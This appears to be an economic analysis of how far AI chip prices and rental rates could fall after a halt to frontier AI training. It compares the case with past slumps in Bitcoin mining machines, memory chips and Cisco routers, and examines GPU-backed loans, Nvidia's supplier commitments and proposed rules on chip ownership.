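In 2022 the price of a coin fell 65% and miners' combined speed grew 41%, so income per unit of speed fell to 0.35 / 1.41, or about a quarter of its earlier level. The cryptocurrency company Galaxy reports almost the same fall, 76%. It says the combined speed kept growing largely because miners had ordered machines in 2021 for delivery in 2022, which means that orders from the boom deepened the slump.

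Miners' income per terahash fell 86% between its 2021 high and its 2022 low, about as much as the price of the most efficient machines did. Profits fell further because miners still had to pay for electricity. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical machine in that class earned about 97% less after electricity costs. Machine prices fell less than profits, presumably because buyers hoped for a recovery. Harper and colleagues calculate that a machine bought in December 2022 would have had to cost only about $5 per terahash to pay for itself as quickly as one bought in early 2021.

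These are open-market prices, and many of the machines were second-hand, so we can't tell from them how far Bitmain, the largest maker, cut its list prices or its margin. Bitmain and its rival MicroBT planned to make fewer machines in 2023, and Harper and colleagues estimate that Bitmain might cut its output by as much as 40%. Hashrate Index (2023) reported that prices were still falling in mid-January 2023, even though mining income had jumped 23% in a week.

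The machines kept getting more efficient during the slump. Bitmain's S19 XP reached miners in July 2022. At the end of that year it earned $127 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with $92 for the older S19 Pro, so it did 38% more mining with the same power. Its price premium over other recent machines grew as mining became less profitable. However, Bitmain had designed the S19 XP and begun taking orders for it during the boom, so its launch is weak evidence of how a slump lasting several years would affect new designs.

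*Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) argues that AI chips lose value the same way mining machines do, because each new generation does more work per unit of electricity. A halt that slowed new designs would reduce this cause of depreciation.

### Memory chips

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the memory that HBM is built from. One company's standard DRAM can usually replace another's, so buyers will switch suppliers for a small saving. The factories are very expensive, and most of their cost stays the same however many chips they produce.

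Prices swing widely as a result. Micron (2018) reported that its average DRAM price had risen by just over 40% in the year to early 2018, so a fall of about 30% would only have returned it to its level of a year earlier. Prices fell later in 2018 and in 2019, but Micron's gross margin stayed positive.

The slump of 2022–23 was much worse. The figures below come from Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September.

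| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Cost of goods sold | $16.9 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Gross margin | 45.2% | −9.1% |
| Research and development | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Net capital spending | $12.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

Micron's gross margin was −17.8% in the quarter to June 2023 and −10.8% in the quarter to August, and the company forecast about −6% for the next quarter.

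Charges for unsold inventory caused most of the fall in Nvidia's margin during its slumps, but they explain little of the fall at Micron. Micron wrote down its inventory by $1.83 billion, then sold some of that inventory within the year, which reduced the net effect to $987 million. This accounts for only 6 of the 54 percentage points by which its margin fell.

Most of the rest must have come from lower prices. Micron's revenue fell from 1.82 times the cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022 to 0.97 times in fiscal 2023, excluding the write-downs. If the cost of making a chip stayed the same, Micron's average price fell by 47%. Memory usually gets cheaper to make each year, which would make the true fall larger, but underused factories raise the cost of each chip, which would make it smaller.

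Micron had good reason to keep selling at these prices. It recorded $7.8 billion of depreciation and amortisation that year, mostly for factories and equipment it had already paid for. Stopping production would not have recovered that money. Its operations still brought in $1.6 billion in cash, although it reported a gross loss.

Nvidia would have less reason than the memory makers to sell below cost, because it buys its parts from other companies. If it makes one fewer chip, it saves almost all of that chip's cost, unless it has already committed to buying the parts. The memory makers own their factories, so they might cut prices more deeply than Nvidia in a slump.

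Micron also cut production, at first by starting about 20% fewer silicon wafers, according to a company statement on TechPowerUp. Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023) reported that the cut was approaching 30% by June 2023. (NAND is flash memory, used for storage.) The value of Micron's unsold stock still rose from $6.7 billion to $8.4 billion over the fiscal year.

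Prices began to recover around September 2023. In its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), Micron said some customers were buying early to take advantage of "unsustainably low pricing". Micron's revenue had been more than twice as high 15 months earlier, in the quarter to June 2022. The lowest prices didn't last long, partly because buyers expected them to end. Three years later, the industry was in a severe shortage.

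### Network equipment after 2001

In the late 1990s, internet start-ups and telecom companies bought huge amounts of network equipment. Much of it came from Cisco, the leading maker of the routers and switches that direct network traffic. Many of the buyers then went bankrupt, and their equipment was auctioned.

Dataquest's *Tech Backwash*, a reprint of a 2001 BusinessWeek article, describes the sale of equipment from ZipLink, a failed internet company, some of it less than a year old and still in its shipping crates. Computerworld New Zealand followed online auctions the same year. CIO's *Good Stuff Cheap* draws on interviews with dealers, and Hicks's *Waiting for Broadband* (2002) draws on interviews with buyers.

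| Equipment | Price new | Second-hand price | Share of new price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco 7500 router | $150,000 | $1,850 | 1% | Dataquest |
| Cisco AS5300 access server | $50,000 | $4,200 | 8% | Computerworld New Zealand |
| Cisco 3640 router | about $5,000 | about $1,000 | about 20% | Hicks |
| Sun storage system, still in its box | $55,000 | $17,500 | 32% | CIO |

The energy company Enron built a broadband network that hardly anyone used. Its nearly new equipment was on offer for six cents on the dollar, according to eWeek's *Enron Broadband Delivered Nothing But Trouble* (2002).

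Comparing these prices with the price of new equipment exaggerates the effect of the slump, because used routers were cheap even in the boom. Associated Press (2001) reports that a Cisco router costing $10,200 new sold second-hand for $3,500–4,000 in early 2000 and $2,500–3,000 a year later, a fall of about 27%. eWeek's *Networking Gear Hot Ticket on eBay* (2002) describes a buyer who paid about $6,000 for a larger used router that usually cost $15,000, by using eBay listings to bargain with a dealer and buying some of the parts separately. Resale prices therefore fell by perhaps a quarter to three fifths, and the much lower auction prices went to buyers who could take whatever a bankrupt company had left.

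In *Buyer Beware of Telecom Gear* (Carlson, 2002), a dealer said that a lot of equipment would not sell, but that large general-purpose routers sold very well because universities and hospitals, as well as telecom companies, could use them.

#### Cisco's write-off and its margin

In the quarter to April 2001, Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for surplus inventory and parts it had agreed to buy. Its gross margin for the fiscal year fell from 64.4% to 49.7%, according to Cisco (2001). The charge, minus the part Cisco later reversed, accounts for 9 of those 15 percentage points.

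Prices of new equipment seem to have fallen little that year. Cisco also publishes a "standard margin", which reflects discounts but leaves out write-offs and factory overheads. It was 73.0% in the Americas, up from 72.8% the year before, and changed by no more than 1.5 points in any region. But the fiscal year ended in July 2001, so it included several months before the slump.

Cisco sold very little of the surplus. By the end of July it had used $572 million of the $2.25 billion it had set aside. More than half of the $572 million went to settling contracts with suppliers, $105 million covered stock it scrapped, and only $89 million covered stock it sold. The head of Cisco New Zealand told Computerworld New Zealand that the surplus, which he described as components, would not return to the market.

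The margin recovered within a year and then kept rising. The results for the two April quarters come from Cisco (2002), those for the October quarters from a later Cisco (2002) report, and the last figure from IT World Canada.

| Quarter ending | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| April 2001 | 7% |
| October 2001 | 61% |
| April 2002 | 64% |
| October 2002 | 69% |
| January 2003 | 70% |

By early 2003 Cisco had cut prices in nine of its ten product lines over several months, IT World Canada reports. Its costs still fell from 39% of revenue in the October 2001 quarter to 30% in January 2003, so they must have fallen faster than prices, and Cisco kept a large part of the saving. With the same mix of products, unit cost would have fallen 25% if prices were unchanged, and about a third if prices fell 10%.

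#### Why used routers didn't force down the price of new ones

A used Cisco router was a poor substitute for a new one, partly because Cisco controlled the software and support. One buyer told CIO magazine that Cisco wanted up to $6,000 to inspect each used machine before supporting it, and up to $3,150 a year for software licences. Those fees could exceed the cost of a $2,750 router. Large companies also wanted warranties and networks built to order, so most of the demand for used equipment came from smaller firms with technical skills.

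Used equipment did put some pressure on prices. A dealer told CIO that vendors started cutting prices as soon as a customer mentioned used equipment. Cisco later estimated that unofficial resales cost it $200–300 million a year, according to IT World Canada's *Cisco takes on*. That equals 1–2% of its fiscal 2001 product sales.

### Which of these markets do AI chips resemble?

The table compares the three slumps. The memory price is the estimate from Micron's accounts, and the margins of Micron and Cisco are for whole fiscal years.

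| Market | Fall in price | Fall in seller's gross margin | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin machines, 2021–22 | 88% | Not known | None after 20 months |
| Memory, 2022–23 | About 47% | 54 points | Prices turned after about 15 months, with margins still negative |
| Cisco equipment, 2001–02 | Small at first for new equipment, 27–60% for two used routers | 15 points | Margin back near its old level after 12 months |

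AI chips have several uses, which makes them safer than Bitcoin mining machines if only one use disappears. If training halted, owners could switch their chips to inference, much as routers from failed telecom companies went to hospitals and universities. More computing power also lets people use AI for more things, while extra mining machines only divide the same coins among more owners. But if the price of tokens fell sharply while chips ordered during the boom kept arriving, every AI chip would earn less, and mining machines would be a better guide to chip prices than telecom routers.

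Like Cisco, Nvidia has a dominant position, software that ties customers to its products, and large commitments to suppliers. Cisco's experience suggests that such a company can write off its surplus and keep most of its margin, even when nearly new equipment sells for very little. But Nvidia would probably fare worse than Cisco did. Cloud companies and AI developers can run used chips without much help from the vendor, and a few of them buy a large share of Nvidia's output. A halt could also free millions of recent, working chips, a far larger share of the market than the used routers that competed with Cisco.

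Memory is the part of an AI chip's cost most likely to collapse. It makes up 62% of the cost of a Vera Rubin Superchip, so if memory prices fell by 47%, as Micron's apparently did, the Superchip would cost 29% less to make. Memory prices are now much further above cost than they were in 2022, so they could fall by more than 47%. But HBM may not behave like ordinary DRAM, because makers tailor it more closely to particular chips and sell much of it under long contracts.

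FLOP per dollar would then rise by 40% if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, but by only 8% if it cut the price of the example $40,000 chip by the dollar amount it saved. Cisco's margin rose as its costs fell, so it passed on less of its savings than it would have at a constant percentage margin.

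## How far could prices fall, and what would hold them up?

Two floors limit how far AI chip prices could fall. Nvidia won't keep making a chip for long if it sells for less than its cash cost of production. An owner will keep an installed chip running only while its rent covers electricity, cooling, space and upkeep.

### The cost of making a new chip

The cash cost of a new B200 is the money Nvidia saves by not making it. On the earlier estimates, which leave out research, this cost is $6,400 at the old memory price and $10,000 if memory costs $30 a gigabyte.

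This floor would probably fall in a slump. Part of the cost is profit for memory makers, and if they gave up their whole margin, a chip that now costs $10,000 to make would cost about $5,000. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts lower the floor too. If it had to pay for a B200's dies, memory and packaging anyway, it would save only about $500 by leaving the chip unfinished. Nvidia would still try to charge much more than that, but at any price above it, Nvidia would lose less by selling the chip than by not finishing it.

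### The cost of running an installed chip

A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt. Nvidia rates a server with eight of them at about 14.3 kilowatts, so each chip's share is about 1.8 kilowatts, including conventional processors, networking and fans. Cooling and power losses add perhaps 20%, for a total of 2.1 kilowatts. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, an assumed price close to what American industrial users pay, electricity costs $0.17 an hour per chip.

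Owners also have to replace chips that fail. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) puts the failure rate of data-centre GPUs at roughly 9% a year. If the owner replaces each failed chip with a used one for $5,000, repairs cost $450 per installed chip each year, or $0.05 an hour. Staff, insurance and software might add another $0.05. That would bring the running cost to $0.27 an hour for an owner whose building would otherwise stand empty.

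Owners who rent their space, or could let it to someone else, also have to count the cost of that space. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, which works out at about $25,000 for one B200's share of the site. Spread over 15 years at 8% interest, this comes to $0.34 an hour.

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for one B200, per hour | Running cost in a building already paid for | Running cost including space |
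|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.11 | $0.21 | $0.55 |
| $0.08 | $0.17 | $0.27 | $0.61 |
| $0.15 | $0.32 | $0.42 | $0.76 |

At the end of November 2026 a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, 35 times the running cost of $0.27. Even when rents were falling in 2025, the lowest price in figures relayed by DSHR's Blog was about $2.80, still ten times the running cost.

### Why installed chips would set the price

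The two floors are easier to compare as hourly rents. A new B200 needs a server, a network and a building. Epoch's model implies about $54,000 of computing hardware per B200, with $35,000 for the chip and $19,000 for the rest. If Nvidia sold the chip at a cash cost of $10,000, the buyer would spend $29,000 on hardware, or $0.83 an hour over five years at 8% interest. Running costs would raise the rent the buyer needs to $1.10, or $1.44 if it also had to pay for space.

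At rents between $0.27 and $1.10, nobody would buy a new B200 even at cost, but owners would keep running the ones they have. The range is wide because owners spend most of the money up front and can't get it back by switching the chip off. Below $0.81, buyers would lose money even on a free chip, because they would still have to pay for the server and network.

The supply of computing would therefore shrink only slowly if Nvidia stopped production. If 9% of chips failed each year and none were repaired, 91% would still work after one year and 62% after five. In a deep slump, competition among the owners of these chips would set the rent, which would determine how much buyers would pay for a new chip.

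It would also decide the value of used ones. With R for the hourly rent and c for the running cost, a chip and its share of the server are worth

V = (R − c) × 8,760 × A,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and A converts a yearly income into a sum today. For three remaining years at 8% interest, A is 2.58. At a rent of $1.00, a B200 with its share of the server is worth about $16,500, or 30% of the original $54,000. At $0.50 it is worth $5,200, or 10%. Halving the rent cuts the value by more than two thirds, because the running cost stays the same.

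Older chips would become unprofitable to run first, because they use more electricity for the same work. The table uses the same assumptions for power and upkeep and compares chips by their peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Running cost per hour | How many times faster a B200 is | B200 rent at which the chip stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.18 | 7.2 | $1.30 |
| H100 | $0.22 | 2.3 | $0.51 |
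| B200 | $0.27 | 1 | $0.27 |

As owners switched off A100s and then H100s, they would remove some of the surplus and slow the fall in the B200's rent. Some old chips would stay in use longer than the table implies, because much inference depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

The surplus needed to push rents down this far depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If there is x times as much computing as people would use at the starting rent, and demand has a constant price elasticity e, the rent falls to x^(−1/e) times its old level. The next table uses an elasticity of 0.7, the middle of the range estimated earlier from token prices.

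| Starting rent for a B200 | Surplus that stops sales of new chips (rent of $1.10) | Surplus that brings rent down to running cost ($0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| $9.52 (November 2026) | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| $2.80 (low in 2025) | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |

A halt to frontier R&D would leave about 1.25 times as much computing as the other uses need. If chips already on order then doubled the total, there would be 2.5 times as much as they need. With that surplus, a B200 would still earn about $2.57 an hour if rents fell from November's level, but about $0.76 if they fell from the 2025 level. The lower rent is too little to justify buying new chips but well above the cost of running existing ones.

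These calculations apply an elasticity measured over small price changes to much larger ones. They also assume that people value AI as much as before. In a market crash they might value it less, and the same surplus could then push rents lower. Still, a halt alone seems unlikely to bring rents down to running cost, though it could plausibly stop sales of new chips for a time.

### Chip lifetimes and the resale market

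Cloud companies usually assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that resale prices don't justify that assumption. Nvidia answers that chips move from training to inference and then to other heavy computing. Kshirsagar replies that this works only if there are enough later users, new chips don't arrive faster than those users can absorb old ones, and rents show that old chips are in demand.

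He finds that none of the three conditions is met. Most companies rent computing instead of buying old chips to run themselves. Nvidia releases a better generation every 12 to 18 months. A buyer of used chips needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that have too many chips to sell. In December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which he describes as operating cost plus a small margin.

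That description doesn't fit the running costs calculated here. Owners had no reason to switch anything off at a rent of $2.10 an hour, which is almost ten times the $0.22 it costs to keep an H100 running and more than the $1.57 for a whole data centre, hardware included.

Rents then rose, reaching $2.95 an hour for an H100 by 28 November 2026. That is 40% more than Kshirsagar's figure, though the two numbers come from different indices. SemiAnalysis' survey, which uses one method throughout, shows a similar rise. Once Blackwell chips were common, customers renewed contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the old price, whereas Kshirsagar had expected H100s to become uneconomic at that point in data centres short of power.

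One reason may be that he relied on an index in which Blackwell is about 25 times as efficient. Blackwell is that much more efficient only on some workloads. On peak 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 does about 1.6 times as much per kilowatt as an H100.

But rising rents in a shortage are weak evidence about resale prices in a glut, and his argument is mainly about a glut. He compares chips with Tesla cars, which lost 25–30% of their second-hand value a year after the company cut its prices for new ones. The same would happen to GPUs. If Nvidia sold new B200s for $16,000, nobody would pay $20,000 for a used one, and the collateral of every company that had borrowed against its B200s would lose value.

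New generations of chips also lower the value of older chips as collateral. DSHR's Blog gives the example of a borrower that defaults after a year, when a better generation is six months away. A lender that spreads the cost evenly over five years would value the chips at 80% of the purchase price, while a buyer might offer 20%. A halt that stopped new designs would narrow that gap if it lasted.

### Loans secured on GPUs

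Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, borrow heavily to buy GPUs and pledge the chips as security. If they can't repay, their lenders can take the chips and sell them.

The largest recent deal summarised in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) is a lease on up to $51.3 billion of GPUs for SpaceX. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo buys the chips. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost at the start and repays the other 85% over 19 quarters at about 8.3% interest. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) calls this a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning that SpaceX must pay whatever happens. The creditors want to be sure they could still sell the chips if SpaceX defaulted, and worry that it might have sent some of them into orbit by then.

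CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, pays 7% interest on a loan secured on equipment that serves Meta. The lenders rely mainly on Meta's contract for repayment. CoreWeave pays 9% and 11% on two newer loans that it guarantees itself, and 15% on one from July 2023. Lenders evidently trust a contract with a rich customer more than the resale value of the chips.

The 11% loan covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs and runs for about four and a half years. CoreWeave writes off its equipment over six years, so it has to repay the loan well before it has fully written off the chips. The table shows what borrowers owe as a share of the purchase price if they repay in equal instalments from the start.

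| Age of the chips | Owed on SpaceX's lease | Owed on CoreWeave's 11% loan | Book value over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 year | 67% | 54% | 83% |
| 2 years | 49% | 39% | 67% |
| 3 years | 31% | 23% | 50% |

Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that pledged GPUs lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans. On these terms, whether that happens depends on rents. By the formula above, a two-year-old B200 with three years left is worth 39% of its original cost at a rent of about $1.20 an hour and 49% at about $1.45. Lenders are covered above those rents and lose money below them. Older loans may have looser terms, and the break-even rent is higher for a chip that stands idle for part of the year.

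Installed computing has been tripling each year, so about two thirds of it is less than a year old. Borrowers have repaid little of what they owe on that newer hardware, so after a sudden halt lenders would still be owed close to the full amount on many loans.

Credit was already tight before any halt. Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Feeley quotes Musk saying that lenders have cut off almost every company without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds face failure or takeover. Musk's own company had just borrowed about $40 billion, so he was also describing an advantage over his competitors. In Indonesia, underwriters of a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore missed their October target for selling it on to other lenders. The strain showed mainly in loans that were not made. Lenders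 do not appear to have seized a large cluster, which would have tested what the collateral is worth.

A default does not have to lead to an auction. In 2025 xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, borrowed $5 billion. McNulty explains that if xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they had recovered their money. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) also expects a failed neocloud's equipment to be sold or change hands, probably at a new price, rather than disappear.

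The theory of forced sales predicts a low purchase price for such equipment but little change in rents, as long as the new owner keeps it running. A lender might push rents down further than the previous owner did, since it wants cash soon and has no other prices to protect. But McNulty doubts that lenders could easily run what they seized. A large cluster breaks constantly, and much of its value depends on staff who know its faults and may leave. A badly run cluster would supply less computing, which would help keep rents up elsewhere.

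### Parts Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers could put more new chips on a falling market. These commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *What AI bubble?*), and had reached $390 billion by October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). They grew almost eightfold in a year, while quarterly revenue doubled.

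Nvidia's products cost it about $29 billion in the October quarter, so the $390 billion of commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate, or less than two years if production doubles. GF Securities estimates that the parts for a Vera Rubin rack cost $2.1 million. At that price, the commitments would pay for about 186,000 racks with 13 million GPUs, which is more than half the number of AI chips JPMorgan expects the whole industry to ship in 2027. The true number would be lower because, according to Hudson Labs, the commitments include manufacturing facilities and data-centre infrastructure as well as memory.

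After a halt, Nvidia could pay suppliers to release it from its contracts, ask them to deliver later, or take the parts and decide whether to build chips from them. Memory makers would have more reason than TSMC to hold Nvidia to its contracts, because they have few other customers for HBM. But they also want Nvidia's future business, so they might accept a delay.

Nvidia has written off parts before, as it did for the H20. A summary of the *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025* shows that the company was still carrying $2.8 billion for excess purchase obligations on that date, about 5.5% of its supply commitments. It could easily afford charges of that size. But the whole $390 billion equals five quarters of operating profit at the record October rate, and profit would be falling when the bills came due.

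For a large part of these commitments, Nvidia might therefore prefer to build the chips and accept a lower price. Those chips would add to a surplus that already included the idle training chips, and once installed they would keep competing for years.

### Production cuts and long contracts

Nvidia, Micron and Bitmain all cut output in earlier slumps. A cut in AI chip production would protect the price of new chips, but it could reduce a surplus of installed chips only slowly. How the cut affects rents depends on whether demand is still growing. If capacity is 2.5 times what users want at the old rent and demand doubles every year, stopping all new installations would clear the surplus in about 16 months. If demand doesn't grow, the surplus would shrink only as chips fail.

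Long contracts slow the fall for individual owners. AI developers rent many of their chips for four or five years, and most of these contracts began recently. If installed computing power has tripled each year, only about 4% of it is more than three years old, so few four-year contracts would end in the first year of a halt. Owners would keep receiving the old rent as long as their customers could pay.

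The market rent could still fall, because a developer that must pay for idle chips gains from subletting them at almost any price above the cost of running them. Long contracts move the loss from the owner to the renter and make forced sales less likely, but they don't keep the chips off the market. A developer might also argue that a legal halt excused it from its contract, but that would be hard to argue if the chips could still lawfully run inference.

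### Nvidia's guarantees to customers

Nvidia has also promised to support the companies that buy its chips. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement with an initial value of $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must, until April 2032, buy any CoreWeave cloud capacity that other customers don't take. At $3 per GPU per hour, that sum would rent about 240,000 GPUs for a year, or 37,000 for the whole term. CoreWeave has less reason to cut its rental prices while Nvidia pays for unsold capacity.

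Nvidia's revenue guarantees to other neoclouds could have a similar effect. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* shows how large such support has become.

Nvidia's formal guarantees are capped at $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that is for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. Jon Peddie Research reports that this guarantee covers land, power and buildings, not chips, and takes effect in phases as data centres become ready, probably from Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. A halt in 2027 might therefore come before most of the guarantee applied. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Kress promised to remain selective about future support.

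These promises would hold up GPU rental prices only where Nvidia took capacity off the market. If it paid for unsold GPUs and then rented them out itself, supply would be unchanged. Supporting a building keeps a place open for Nvidia's chips but doesn't hold up their price. The guarantees would also fall due at the same time, since the customers Nvidia supports all depend on demand for AI.

Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion from investment firms for data centres could give it another reason to keep prices high. The plan relies on loans backed by chips. Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia might guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' residual value in some deals. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would have to pay if the used chips were worth less than it promised. Cutting the price of new chips would make that payment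 more likely.

Nvidia maintains that its chips can earn money for a decade, but lenders want more protection. Bankers told Reuters that Nvidia may have to guarantee every deal unless a customer with a strong credit rating provides enough revenue to repay the debt. The more Nvidia guarantees, the more a price cut would cost it. That should make Nvidia slower to cut prices at the start of a slump, but the guarantees would also leave it with less cash if the slump lasted.

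### Racks that are hard to resell

Much of the newest hardware would not reach the second-hand market as single chips, because Nvidia sells its leading systems as liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and draws well over 100 kilowatts, so an ordinary server room can't power or cool one. Buyers could split a rack into smaller pieces, but they would lose the fast links between its GPUs, which are part of what the first owner paid for.

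This makes it harder for used hardware to undercut new chips, as Cisco's control of software and support did for routers. But it also leaves the seller of a used rack with fewer bidders and a lower price. Feeley expects lenders to recover most of their money from sites with a power connection and to treat the GPUs in them like ordinary stock. A buyer could take over the whole site and leave the racks where they are.

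### Rules on chips during a halt

An agreement to halt training might also regulate who can own chips and where. The most detailed published proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt. It would cap the size of training runs but let people keep using existing AI. Countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. They would also track new chips from production through sale to installation.

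That limit is low. A single server with eight B200s has the computing power of about 18 H100s, so almost any business that owned one would have to hand it over, sell it or place it in a monitored site. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) suggest an even lower limit of eight of the best GPUs of 2024.

Such rules would affect purchase prices and rents differently. Thousands of small owners would have to sell or move their chips at the same time, and the only lawful buyers of large quantities would be operators of approved facilities, who could bargain for very low prices. But chips couldn't be used while in transit or awaiting inspection, and some sites might never qualify. Renters would therefore have less computing to choose from and might pay more, at least during the move.

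Monitoring would also make GPUs worse collateral. A lender that seized a cluster could sell it only to a buyer with an approved site, so new loans would become more expensive. If governments also limited chip production to prevent a compute overhang, the cost of making a chip would no longer be a useful guide to its price. Buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips, as they did during the shortage, and could pay far more than either floor. If a few developers halted voluntarily, none of these rules would apply, and surplus chips could go to anyone willing to buy or rent them.

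## How large would the jump be, and would it last?

A cut in chip prices is easier to judge against the progress that buyers would have had without it. Suppose FLOP per dollar normally grows by a fraction g each year, and a price cut multiplies it by J at once. The cut is then worth

ln(J) / ln(1 + g)

years of ordinary progress, where ln is the natural logarithm. At an illustrative growth rate of 35% a year, doubling FLOP per dollar is worth 2.3 years and quadrupling it is worth 4.6 years. At the measured rate of 49%, the same jumps are worth 1.7 and 3.5 years. The faster chips normally improve, the sooner buyers would have reached the same point anyway.

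### How long a lead would last

A halt that lowered prices would probably slow design work too. If growth falls from g to h, buyers start J times ahead of the old trend and lose part of that lead each year. It is gone after

ln(J) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

years. The table assumes that growth falls to 15%, which is also only an illustration. The first two jumps come from earlier examples: FLOP per dollar rises 1.14 times when half the buyers leave in the pricing model, and 1.4 times when Nvidia's margin falls from 75% to 65%.

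| Jump in FLOP per dollar | Worth at 35% growth | Worth at 49% growth | Lead lasts if growth falls from 35% to 15% | Lead lasts if growth falls from 49% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 times | 4.6 years | 3.5 years | 8.6 years | 5.4 years |

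The slowdown might not begin at once, because chip companies would have nearly finished designs when the halt began. If those designs kept growth on its old path for two years, every lead in the last two columns would last two years longer.

Chips also improve unevenly, which a smooth growth rate doesn't show. In Epoch AI's data, a GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025. Halving the price of every chip would double performance per dollar, which is slightly less than the gain from that one change of generation.

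A price cut is worth much more for work limited by memory, because memory per dollar improves slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it takes eight to nine years to double. Halving chip prices would halve the cost of memory as well as arithmetic, so some inference operators would get eight to nine years of progress at once.

A price cut doesn't improve performance per watt, which Del Sozzo and colleagues find has risen faster than performance per dollar. An owner whose site has no spare power can't install more chips, even if they get cheaper. Replacing H100s with B200s, however, would give that owner about 1.6 times as much peak 16-bit arithmetic from the same power supply.

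### What the builder of a whole data centre gains

If chips make up a share s of a data centre's cost and their price falls to 1/J of its old level, computing per dollar rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / J).

If s is 60%, halving the chip price gives 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 times as much computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* does give a figure of 60%, but for whole servers, which contain more than AI chips. That figure is also a share of the total cost of ownership, which combines running costs with the yearly cost of the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt site needs up front.

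Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attributes 39% of a data center's capital cost to GPUs, about 13% to networking, and close to a third to mechanical and electrical systems. Cottier and colleagues put chips at 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training runs, but their total leaves out the building.

Chips make up a larger share of yearly cost than of capital cost, because they wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of servers and networks as a cost each year, compared with 13% for the facility. It puts servers at 60% of yearly cost, and the GPUs' share can be estimated from Bernstein's figures. In those figures, a rack and its part of the site cost $5.9 million, including $3.4 million for computing hardware. GPUs account for $2.3 million of that hardware and networking for $0.8 million,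 so GPUs are about 87% of the hardware cost excluding networking. Taking 87% of Epoch's 60% gives 52% of yearly cost, which is a better value for s than 60% if only the GPUs become cheaper.

The discount could extend beyond GPUs, since Nvidia also sells much of the other equipment in a rack. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the server maker's figures for the newest generation. A one-gigawatt site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, for a total of $32 billion, or 69% of the capital cost.

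| What becomes cheaper | Share of cost | Gain if its price halves | Gain if its price falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, as a share of capital cost | 39% | 1.24 times | 1.41 times |
| GPUs, as a share of yearly cost | 52% | 1.35 times | 1.64 times |
| Whole servers, as a share of yearly cost | 60% | 1.43 times | 1.82 times |
| Whole Vera Rubin racks, as a share of capital cost | 69% | 1.53 times | 2.07 times |

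The formula also reproduces Bernstein's estimate that a builder could buy nearly 19% more racks if the chip margin fell from about 70% to 50%. A chip would then cost 60% of its old price, and with s at 39%, computing per dollar would rise by 18.5%. Bernstein puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of all spending on a data centre. If Nvidia gave up all of that profit, the builder would get 1.4 times as much computing for the same capital.

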